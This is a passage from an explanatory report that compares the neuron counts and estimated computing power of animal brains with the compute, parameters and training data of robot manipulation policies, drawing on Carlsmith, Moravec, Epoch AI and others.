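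The researchers preserve the brain, divide it into parts such as the cortex and cerebellum, and grind each part up in detergent. This breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei in a small sample of the liquid, scaled up to the full volume, gives the number of cells. An antibody that marks the nuclei of neurons then shows what fraction of the cells are neurons:

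neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × fraction marked as neurons

A count takes about a day, and repeated estimates vary by less than 10%. *All brains are made of this* notes that the results are similar to those of modern counts on slices.

The table gives rounded averages from the group's counts. The figure for the squirrel's cerebellum is a rough estimate that assumes four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, that is about the usual ratio in mammals.

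| Species | Whole brain | Cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 14 million | 42 million |
| Grey squirrel | 454 million | 77 million | about 310 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | 69 billion |

Even the human figures are approximate. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies that put the average number of neurons in the cortex at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. In each study, some people had at least twice as many as others.

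Brain weight is a poor guide to these neuron counts because rodent and primate brains scale differently. Among rodents and their close relatives, species with more neurons also have larger neurons, counting branches and fibres, so the neurons are less densely packed. Average neuron size changes much less among primates. Herculano-Houzel finds that brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power of about 1.5 in the rodent group and about 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent brain about 32 times heavier, but a primate brain a little more than ten times heavier.

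*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) compares the capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain, to the capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs 52 grams. Formulas fitted to brain mass and neuron count predict about 2 billion neurons for the capybara and 4 billion for the capuchin. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 20 kilograms, if the rodent formula held far beyond the size of any real rodent.

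### Do dexterous animals have bigger brains?

Among primates, species with larger brains apparently have longer thumbs relative to their fingers, though the effect is modest. Baker and colleagues modeled the length of a thumb bone using the length of a finger bone and the mass of the brain, all on logarithmic scales. The coefficient for brain mass is 0.11 to 0.13, so of two species with equally long finger bones, one with twice the brain mass should have a thumb bone about 8 or 9% longer.

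Larger animals tend to have both larger hands and larger brains, so body size alone could produce the link. Baker and colleagues controlled for this mainly by including finger length. Adding body size as well made no significant difference in 98% of their analyses, and the link remained. Related species also resemble one another because they inherited the same traits, so the 95 species are not 95 independent cases. To account for this, the researchers used a model in which close relatives are expected to be alike, and the result held across 100 possible versions of the primate family tree. It also held without humans and their extinct relatives.

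Thumb length is only a stand-in for dexterity, so for 41 species Baker and colleagues also used an estimate of how far the thumb and index finger can move a small object held between them. Species with larger brains scored higher on that measure too.

Diet is harder to rule out because the main model does not include it. A primate that digs insects out of bark or opens hard fruit needs capable hands and may also need a good memory for where such food is. Both demands could enlarge the brain. Heldstab's team found that the complexity of food handling in primates evolved together with both brain size and life on the ground, so way of life probably has some influence.

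Species with longer thumbs tended to have a larger neocortex, which is most of the cortex, but not a larger cerebellum. This surprised Baker and colleagues because the cerebellum does so much for fine movement. The result is weak evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to object handling, since the comparison covered only 49 species and a brain region can matter for a skill without growing along with it.

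The pattern is less clear outside primates. Baker and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison of carnivores by Iwaniuk, Pellis and Whishaw, which found no correlation between brain size and forelimb dexterity. Brain size may have been the wrong measure. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons* reports that raccoons, which are known for feeling and handling their food, have 438 million neurons in the cortex, while cats have 250 million in a cortex of the same mass. But raccoons and cats differ in many other ways, and two species are too few to establish a rule.

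The number of neurons in the whole brain can also be misleading. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. They suggest this concentration might be related to specialised sensing and movement, and the trunk is an obvious candidate.

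Across species, finger skill correlates more closely with direct connections from cortex to motor neurons than with brain size. Sobinov and Bensmaia know of no animal with highly independent fingers that lacks these connections. Recordings from raccoons and kinkajous, which are also reputed to be dexterous, found no sign of them, but closer study showed that these animals' grasps are less varied than those of primates. The altered mice add some experimental evidence for the link between these connections and finger skill, while the link between thumbs and brains has none.

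### How much of the brain to count

Comparing brains with robot computers requires an estimate of how many neurons an animal uses for manipulation. The experiments cannot provide this estimate directly, because an area essential for handling may also have other functions, and an animal may recover from losing an area it normally uses. A range of about 2 to 30% of the brain's neurons seems reasonable for all four species, though both ends rest partly on judgement.

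The low figure counts only the hand's part of the primary motor and touch areas, which in primates is a little over a fifth of each. If the two areas together make up about a tenth of the cortex, the hand's part is about 2% of the cortex. Applying the same percentage to the cerebellum and the rest of the brain gives the low total. In rodents, motor and touch areas cover more of the cortex, but the whiskers and face take up much of the touch area, so 2% is a plausible minimum there too.

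The high figure adds the rest of the primary motor and touch areas, because reaching involves the arm and trunk. It also adds the premotor and parietal regions that prepare a grasp. It includes only some of the visual cortex, because monkeys also use sight to find their way, recognise one another and avoid predators. Counting all of it would push a monkey's total well above 30%.

| Species | Low estimate (2%) | High estimate (30%) |
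|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1.4 million | 21 million |
| Grey squirrel | 9 million | 140 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 130 million | 1.9 billion |
| Human | 1.7 billion | 26 billion |

The cerebellum is the largest source of uncertainty in these estimates. It holds about 60% of a mouse's neurons and 80% of a human's, so most of each estimate depends on assuming that manipulation uses the same share of the cerebellum as of the cortex. Most cerebellar neurons are also very small and have few inputs, which affects the conversion from neurons to computing power.

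Whether the low or high estimate is the fairer comparison depends on the robot's task. The low estimate is fairer if the object's location is already known and the robot only has to carry out a practised grasp. If the robot has to find an unfamiliar object, judge its shape and change its plan when the object moves, the comparison should be nearer the high estimate, because an animal also uses its visual, parietal and premotor areas for that work.

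## Estimates of the computing power behind animal manipulation

To compare an animal's neurons with a robot's computer, researchers have to estimate how much arithmetic would do the work of one neuron. Engineers usually measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that it performs per second. Researchers cannot measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, so they estimate it either by counting the signals that pass between neurons or by finding a program that does the same job as a piece of the brain and using the program's FLOP/s.

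### Counting the signals between neurons

A neuron sends a signal by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, the spike pushes the next neuron slightly towards firing or slightly away from it. The size of the push depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with learning. The usual estimate treats each push as a small amount of arithmetic:

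FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith (2020) used this method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* to estimate the human brain's computing power at 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion FLOP/s (10¹³ to 10¹⁷). The calculation uses roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, and assumes that each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Erdil allows 1 to 100 spikes a second, which gives 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion FLOP/s, but the top of that range looks too high given Lennie's figures.

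The number of operations per spike is the least certain input. In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the next neuron, which takes one operation. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 operations, to cover the rise and fall of a spike's effect over about 20 milliseconds and the changes that store what the animal learns. One engineer estimates that the rise and fall alone takes 40 operations. A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. Simple models of firing need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron and detailed ones about a million, so 100 billion neurons would need about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for this step, the same range as before.

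Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion FLOP/s would be enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. That much may not be necessary. Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge but not whether a better design would need fewer.

The true figure could also lie outside the range. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, even one operation per update would bring the human total to at least 100,000 trillion FLOP/s. The figure could also be lower, because groups of thousands of neurons often vary together in only about ten independent ways, and a program might replace a whole group with little computation. Carlsmith illustrates the risk of overcounting with a computer chip, the V100. Someone who did not understand the chip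 might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and overestimate its operations per second by a factor of 200,000. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a job that programs could already do. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports differences in light, over space or time, in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

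1 million fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching its work would take 100 trillion computer instructions a second. That comes to about 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he thought was too few to simulate a real neuron with its finely timed pulses. His estimate instead assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

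The method assumes that detecting edges and movement is most of the retina's work, and that the rest of the brain computes about as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does. Both assumptions are doubtful. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to huge changes in brightness and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Carlsmith looked at two newer neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells. Scaled up to a whole retina, they would need 10 trillion to 100 trillion FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight because the networks' designers had not tried to make them small, and because predicting every spike may be harder than doing the retina's job.

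Moravec's estimate also depends on his choice to scale from the retina to the brain by volume. The retina's neurons are small and tightly packed, so the brain has only about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count instead would lower his total to between 1 trillion and 10 trillion.

Moravec checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because there is no independent estimate of that fraction.

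### Results for four animals

Carlsmith's inputs describe the human brain, so using them for other species assumes that a mouse's or squirrel's neurons have about as many synapses and fire about as often as a person's. Multiplying synapses per neuron, spikes per second and operations per spike gives 1,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 100 FLOP/s per neuron with the lowest inputs and 10,000 × 1 × 100 = 1 million with the highest. The geometric mean is 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, from about 3,200 synapses, 0.32 spikes a second and 10 operations per spike. A mouse has 71 million neurons, so its middle estimate is about 0.7 trillion FLOP/s.

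The table gives whole-brain estimates in trillions of FLOP/s. The second column uses Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron and counts each instruction as one floating-point operation.

| Species | Low | Moravec's rate | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 71 |
| Grey squirrel | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Rhesus macaque | 0.6 | 6.4 | 64 | 6,400 |
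| Human | 8.6 | 86 | 860 | 86,000 |

If manipulation uses 2 to 30% of an animal's neurons, the totals shrink in proportion. The next table shows the reduced totals, also in trillions of FLOP/s. The middle column varies only the share of neurons, and the last column also varies the conversion from its lowest to its highest value.

| Species | Middle conversion, 2 to 30% of neurons | Full range |
|---|---|---|
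| Mouse | 0.014 to 0.21 | 0.00014 to 21 |
| Grey squirrel | 0.09 to 1.4 | 0.0009 to 140 |
| Rhesus macaque | 1.3 to 19 | 0.013 to 1,900 |
| Human | 17 to 260 | 0.17 to 26,000 |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. The squirrel's upper figure in the middle column, 1.4 trillion FLOP/s, shows what each change would involve.

| Input | Value used | Ten times lower (0.14 trillion) | Ten times higher (14 trillion) |
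|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses per neuron | 3,200 | 320, plausible for small cerebellar cells | 32,000, above the usual estimates |
| Spikes per second | 0.32 | 0.03, if most neurons are nearly silent | 3.2, probably too costly in energy |
| Operations per spike | 10 | 1, a single addition | 100, with room for timing and learning |
| Share used in manipulation | 30% | 3%, near the low estimate | Impossible, as the whole brain gives 4.5 trillion |

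A tenfold error is about as large as the gap between neighbouring species. The squirrel has about 6 times as many neurons as the mouse, the macaque 14 times as many as the squirrel, and the human 13 times as many as the macaque. One wrong input could therefore make the estimate for a squirrel as high as that for a macaque. The ratios between species are more reliable, since an error that affects all four by the same factor cancels out.

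The error would differ between species partly because of the cerebellum, where most neurons have comparatively few synapses. If cerebellar neurons had a tenth as many synapses as other neurons, the whole-brain estimate would fall by about half for a mouse and nearly three-quarters for a human. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the conversion.

### What a robot's policy uses

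The arithmetic for a neural network is simpler because its designers know every part of it. A network divides its input into tokens, which are small pieces such as a patch of an image or part of a word. For each token, it multiplies each of its parameters by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations:

FLOP/s = parameters × 2 × tokens per step × steps per second

The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is fairly small for short inputs.

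In 2025 the robot maker Figure announced Helix, a vision-language-action model that divides the work between two networks. The larger one has about 7 billion parameters and interprets the images and the instruction about 8 times a second. The smaller one has 80 million parameters and turns the result into movements 200 times a second. Suppose that the larger network receives three camera images of 250 tokens each and 50 tokens for the instruction, and that the smaller one receives 100 tokens. The third row of the table describes a hypothetical controller whose only input is a single token of joint and touch sensor readings.

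| Network | Parameters | Tokens per step | Steps per second | Trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 7 billion | 800 | 8 | 90 |
| Small, fast network | 80 million | 100 | 200 | 3.2 |
| Invented sensor-only controller | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The computing power a network needs depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters. If the small network received all 800 tokens at each step, it would need 26 trillion FLOP/s, more than a quarter of what the large one uses. The fast network in the table needs about as much as the 3 to 5 trillion operations a second that Shaoshan Liu gives for a dexterous hand in Communications of the ACM.

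The *ENPIRE* project's policy issues targets 30 times a second. Running the large network at that rate would take about 340 trillion FLOP/s. Many policies run their network less often and plan a short sequence of movements each time. The robot can then move smoothly between runs, but it reacts later if an object slips.

### What a robot's computer can do

NVIDIA rates its Jetson T5000, a computer small enough to fit in a humanoid robot, at 2,070 trillion FLOP/s, and the smaller T4000 at 1,200 trillion. Robot makers can already buy the T5000.

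The ratings for the T5000 and T4000 are for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. For another computer with the T5000's rating of 2,070 trillion FLOP/s, NVIDIA says the figure also assumes sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips the half of the parameters that developers have set to zero. A network that needs all its parameters gets at most half the rated speed. Using 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses are precise enough for synapses, halves the speed again. That leaves about 520 trillion FLOP/s for the T5000 and 300 trillion for the T4000.

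Memory bandwidth also limits how often the chip can run a network. Its 128 gigabytes of memory can deliver 273 gigabytes a second. A network with 7 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 7 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them each time it runs the network, which takes about 26 milliseconds. It therefore cannot run the network more than 39 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Reading the 80-million-parameter network takes only 0.3 milliseconds. This difference is a good reason to split a policy into a large, slow network and a small, fast one.

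### Which animals the machines match

At 520 trillion FLOP/s, the T5000 exceeds every whole-brain estimate for a mouse or a squirrel, though it only just passes the squirrel's high estimate. It exceeds the middle estimate for a macaque but not the high one. It falls short of the middle estimate for a human, though it is about six times as fast as the estimate from Moravec's method. It exceeds the middle estimates for all four species when only the share of the brain used to handle objects is counted.

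A chip rarely reaches its top speed because its arithmetic units have to wait for data. If the T5000 averaged 30% of its top speed, it would run at about 156 trillion FLOP/s. That would cover the full range of estimates for a mouse's or squirrel's manipulation and the middle estimates for a macaque's. It would also be enough to run the two-part policy in the table, which needs about 93 trillion FLOP/s.

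A lack of computing power is therefore a poor explanation for why robots handle objects less well than squirrels do. It would be a good explanation if a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond. With the middle values for synapses and operations, the upper estimate for squirrel manipulation would then be about 4,300 trillion FLOP/s, well above what the T5000 can perform. Carlsmith considers it possible that such frequent updates are needed but does not assume this in the main estimate.

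In the book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". The same year, he forecast that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. His forecast about computers was good, since robot makers can now buy a single module that performs more than 100 trillion operations a second, but animal-level manipulation did not arrive with that computing power.

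### Why equal operations do not give equal ability

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the clearest example of an animal whose behavior researchers cannot reproduce despite having enough computing power. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, its nervous system would need only 0.0003 trillion FLOP/s. Yet in 2020, Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers did not know the strengths of all the connections or how the neurons responded to one another, and faster computers would not provide that information.

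Brains also have more memory relative to their computing power than chips do. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* compares a human brain with NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip. The H100 performs about as many operations as the post attributes to the brain, using about 30 times the power. But it has 80 gigabytes of memory, while storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 100,000 gigabytes.

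At one byte per synapse, which Moravec assumed, a whole mouse brain would take 71 to 710 gigabytes of memory, so it might or might not fit in the 128 gigabytes of the T5000, a robot's computer. The part of a squirrel's brain that handles objects would take 9 to 1,400 gigabytes. Even the lowest estimate for the same part of a macaque's brain, about 128 gigabytes, would fill the T5000's memory.

Robot policies compare very differently with animal brains when measured by parameters instead of operations. A policy with 7 billion parameters uses more FLOP/s than the middle estimate for a macaque's whole brain. But if each parameter counts as one synapse, at 3,200 synapses per neuron, the policy matches about 2.2 million neurons, or 3% of a mouse's brain. The two measures differ because the network uses each parameter thousands of times a second, while a synapse receives less than one spike a second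 on average.

However, counting parameters probably understates the network's size relative to a brain. A network can apply the same parameters to every patch of an image, but an animal's visual system needs separate synapses for each part of the scene. At least in vision, one parameter can therefore replace many synapses. It is unclear how many, so neither measure shows by itself that a policy is as capable as a particular animal's brain. Both also leave out how well training has set the parameters.

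### Branwen's argument from real-time limits

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in the comments on *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* that animal brains might be a misleading guide to how large a robot's network has to be. Animals from ants to elephants have to act quickly or die, so they cannot take five seconds to work out how to move their legs. Branwen suggests that much of a brain's size may be needed to achieve this speed.

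A neural network works in layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before. Extra processors can share the work within a layer, but they cannot start the next layer early. If each of 100 layers takes 10 milliseconds, the answer takes a second however many processors there are. An animal with a tenth of a second to respond can use only a few layers, so it may have to make each one very wide. An animal with more time could use fewer neurons and run signals through them repeatedly.

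When an object slips, a person's grip tightens after about 70 milliseconds, of which the signals spend 30 to 40 travelling to the brain and back. If each neuron in the chain added 5 milliseconds, the remaining time would allow only six to eight in a row. The T5000 takes a comparable time, 26 milliseconds, to read the 7-billion-parameter network once. But a language network of that size typically has about 30 layers, so the chip fits in several times as many successive steps.

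Given time, the jumping spider *Portia* can take long detours to reach prey that is often out of sight for much of the way. *Comparative Cognition* notes that even larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons in their brains, and interprets the detours as a sign that *Portia* holds its prey in memory. If good planning needs so few neurons when there is no hurry, the extra neurons in larger brains may provide speed as well as the ability to do harder tasks.

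Branwen later extended the argument to learning. An animal has to learn in real time, in the real world, and cannot copy what another animal's brain has learned. It cannot inherit much of that knowledge either. Erdil points out that the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify the strengths of 100 trillion synapses.

A robot's developers can avoid these limits. They can pause a simulation while a network works out the best movement, and reset it after a mistake. Once this slow "teacher" performs well, they can train a faster "student" to copy it. Imitating good examples is easier than discovering them by trial and error, and the student can survive responding too late. In 1998, Moravec described a similar arrangement in which factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots, would do the training, and the manufacturer would copy the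 result into every robot.

As supporting evidence, Branwen notes that most robot policies had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while large language models had hundreds of billions. If movement is easier than it looks, animal-level control might need much less computing hardware than the estimates for brains suggest.

### Objections to the argument

Robot policies may be small for reasons other than the ease of the task. Branwen's own example is Gato, a DeepMind network that played games, described images and controlled a robot arm. DeepMind kept it to about a billion parameters so it could control the arm in real time. Gato's size therefore reflects what the available computers could run quickly, rather than how large a network the task needed.

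A shortage of data may limit network size even more. Developers usually choose a network's size partly by how much data they have, since a larger network helps less when data is scarce. Recorded robot movements are in short supply, so we would expect small policies whether manipulation is easy or hard. Companies may also have invested less in large robot models than in language models.

Current policies also do not match animals at handling objects, so we cannot conclude that networks of their size are enough for animal-level manipulation. A small policy that opened unfamiliar nuts as quickly and reliably as a squirrel would be much stronger evidence.

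Body size is another possible explanation for large brains, besides speed. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes the possibility that larger bodies need more neurons for routine work because they have more touch nerves, larger retinas and more muscle fibres to control. If so, a robot's network can be small partly because its gripper has one motor and few sensors. A hand with as many sensors as a squirrel's paw might need a larger network.

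Insects are also a problem for the argument, because they too have to act in real time. Moravec puts a housefly at about 100,000 neurons, while a grey squirrel has about 4,500 times as many. A time limit alone cannot explain that difference. A squirrel does much more than a fly, and doing the extra tasks in time might require many more neurons, but then the difficulty of the tasks still accounts for part of its brain's size.

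*Portia* is weak evidence about the computing power needed to control hands, because it can stop moving while it plans a route. A squirrel catching a falling nut cannot pause. Small networks might be enough to plan how to open the nut but too small to control the catch.

The teacher-and-student method can also sacrifice performance. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* cites a language-model study in which a student a fifth of the teacher's size lost most of the teacher's gain over a small model. Branwen replied that a student could be 99% smaller and still keep about a third of the gain. Both results suggest that a small network can learn from a large one without matching it. Neither concerns robot movements, where the losses could be larger or smaller.

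Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations for small policies by training networks of several sizes on the same robot recordings, then repeating the comparison with ten and a hundred times as many recordings. If the larger networks' advantage grew with the amount of data, today's policies would be small mainly because data are scarce. If the small networks kept up with the larger ones until they could handle objects as well as an animal, Branwen would probably be right that robots need less computing power than animal brains.

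## Estimates of the training and data that manipulation takes

A robot's onboard computer only has to run a finished policy. Training that policy takes much more arithmetic, because developers run the network over all their recordings and adjust its parameters as they go. Researchers measure training in FLOP, a total number of operations, rather than in FLOP/s, a speed. For each token, training takes about 6 operations per parameter, instead of the 2 for running the network, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter contributed to the network's errors:

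training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

### Robot models and frontier models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated the training compute of 26 manipulation models released between 2018 and mid-2025. It took the models from public lists, its own database and suggestions from two roboticists, and kept only those that their developers had tested on a real robot. It then fitted one trend to the 14 robot models that were among the five largest when released, and another to frontier models, the largest AI models of any kind.

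In August 2025, the trend in training compute was at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for robot models and 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier models, a gap of roughly a hundredfold. Using opposite ends of Epoch's 90% ranges for the two trends, the gap could be anywhere from 13-fold to about 540-fold. On the same trends, the gap was about 44-fold at the start of 2018, so training compute for robot models had grown more than fourfold a year without catching up.

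Epoch counted all the training behind any parameter that affects the robot's actions. For RT-2, which Google DeepMind built on a model of images and text, the total includes the training of that model and of two older networks inside it. Most of the counted compute therefore went into training on images and text. Epoch could separate out the robot training for ten models. The largest amount was about 10²³ FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, or about a sixth of that model's total of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

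If only robot training counts, the gap to the frontier is more like two thousandfold. This figure overstates the difference because Epoch left out the compute that developers used to run simulations or generate training data. NVIDIA trained an earlier GR00T model partly on the output of its Cosmos video models, the largest of which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Many of the best robot models come from companies that also train frontier models and could have put far more compute into robots. Epoch infers from this that something limits how much compute a robot model can use well, and suggests a shortage of robot data and perhaps hardware constraints. The companies' behaviour is good evidence that access to chips was not the obstacle. The evidence for a data shortage is weaker, since it comes from correspondence with roboticists and public talks, not from the 26 models.

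"Hardware constraints" could mean the robots' bodies or their onboard computers. A slow onboard computer could reduce the compute used in training, because the robot may need a smaller network to react in time. By the training formula, if the network has a tenth as many parameters and developers have a tenth as many tokens to train it on, training takes a hundredth of the compute.

### Newer training runs

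Robot datasets have grown quickly since Epoch's analysis. Physical Intelligence had people control robots to collect its first large dataset, as the newsletter post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* describes. Much of the newer data comes from people working without robots. Generalist AI, the company behind *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, has people wear sensors as they work, and Xiaomi (2026) relies mostly on handheld grippers. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) and Dyna Robotics (2026) use first-person video.

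| Model | Date | Hours of data | Years of nonstop recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | October 2024 | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| GEN-0 (Generalist AI) | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| EgoScale (NVIDIA) | February 2026 | over 20,000 | 2.3 |
| GEN-1 (Generalist AI) | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | about 107,000 | 12 |
| DYNA-2 (Dyna Robotics) | August 2026 | over 1 million | 114 |

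The companies' announcements give hours of data but not training FLOP. At 800 tokens per step and 8 steps a second, the same inputs used for Helix's large network, one pass of a 7-billion-parameter network through GEN-0's data would take roughly 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Robot models are also getting larger. Koetsier (2026) reports on one with 50 billion parameters in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*. Training a network of that size on a million hours of data would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025.

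GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, makes the gap to the frontier harder to define. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra can control a robot arm directly by choosing exact gripper positions, and that it briefly led a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialised models. Under Epoch's rule, all of Astra's training would count as training for manipulation, so the gap would disappear.

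Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Astra also stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Frontier-scale training seems to be enough for slow, simple handling but not for precise contact, though an imprecise arm might also explain the failures with the puzzle piece.

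Huxiu reports that Astra had no special robot training, but Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that its training included first-person video and teleoperation recordings. If Vedder is right, Astra's success is weaker evidence that general training carries over to robots.

### A lifetime of learning in FLOP

Multiplying an animal's running compute by the seconds it takes to mature gives a rough equivalent of its training compute. Erdil does this for people. A human brain running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 30 years. The table extends the method to other species, using rounded ages of maturity and the whole-brain estimates given earlier.

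| Species | Time to mature | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Full range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 2 months | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Grey squirrel | 1 year | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ to 1.4 × 10²² |
| Rhesus macaque | 4 years | 8 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ to 8 × 10²³ |
| Human | 30 years | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch puts Helix's training compute at 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 600 times the middle estimate for a squirrel and six times the highest. GR00T-N1.5's robot training alone used slightly more than Helix. Even OpenAI's 2018 project on turning objects in a robot hand used 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the middle estimate for a squirrel. A shortage of training compute is therefore unlikely to be why robots handle objects less well than squirrels. It could still be why they handle objects less well than people, because GR00T-N1.5's robot training used only about an eighth of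 the middle estimate for a human.

The comparison is loose. Much of a policy's training was on captions and web text, which a squirrel doesn't need. Some of a brain's operations go to breathing, sleeping and watching for hawks. A young brain is also still growing, so using the full adult rate overstates its total. Squirrels feel what they touch and choose what to try next, while most policies learn from recordings of actions someone else chose.

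A squirrel is awake for perhaps half of the 8,760 hours in its first year. GEN-0's dataset is about 60 times as long as that waking time. Squirrels must learn more from each hour than GEN-0 does, start with more built in, or both.

### What evolution may supply

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who helped propose the embodied Turing test, thinks animals start with a great deal built in. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Understanding the animal brain could help robots wash your dishes*, he points out that squirrels can jump from tree to tree within a few weeks of birth and that mice don't learn to. He thinks genes wire up circuits that guide a young animal's early learning towards what its species needs. On this view, fast learning may not depend on a perfect general learning algorithm.

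The argument is stronger than its example of squirrels and mice, which differ in body as well as brain. The example also concerns jumping rather than handling. The evidence on handling is mixed. New Caledonian crows raised in isolation still made tools, which suggests inherited structure. But most Japanese squirrels from an area without walnuts failed to learn the fast way of opening them, and adult black rats could not learn to strip pine cones. These rodents may inherit the urge to gnaw and turn food, and a period in youth when they learn easily, but need practice to learn the technique.

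The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at 2 bits per base pair, which is far too little to store the strength of every synapse. But a short rule can set up many connections, for instance by linking every neuron of one type to nearby neurons of another type. Erdil concludes that the genome can encode the brain's layout, its learning procedure and some basic instincts. Evolution would then correspond to engineers' search for a good network design and training method, and an animal's lifetime to the training run.

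Erdil argues that frontier AI systems already match or exceed the brain in compute and learn from much more data, so the brain must have better algorithms wherever it still does better. Erdil expects this mainly for evolutionarily old and valuable skills, such as perception and movement, which would explain why they are hard to copy. Erdil thinks people call these skills easy because selection brought nearly everyone close to the same high level, and people judge difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the average.

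The reasoning depends on AI having more data than the brain, which is true of text but less clearly true of touch and movement. Like Moravec's explanation, it also doesn't separate the effect of software from that of hardware.

Robots can also inherit abilities, because developers can train one network on broad data and copy it into every robot before it learns a particular job. Epoch AI notes that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from such a pretrained model. Pretraining supplies some of what a squirrel is born with, but a model pretrained on video and text doesn't give a robot reflexes tuned to its own fingers.

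### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, compares robots with language models instead of animals. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large model of text and images. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings.

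The 100,000 years come from converting tokens into reading time. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words a minute. At those rates, an example training set of 20 trillion tokens gives nearly the same answer as Goldberg's:

20 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 = 51 billion minutes, or about 98,000 years without a break

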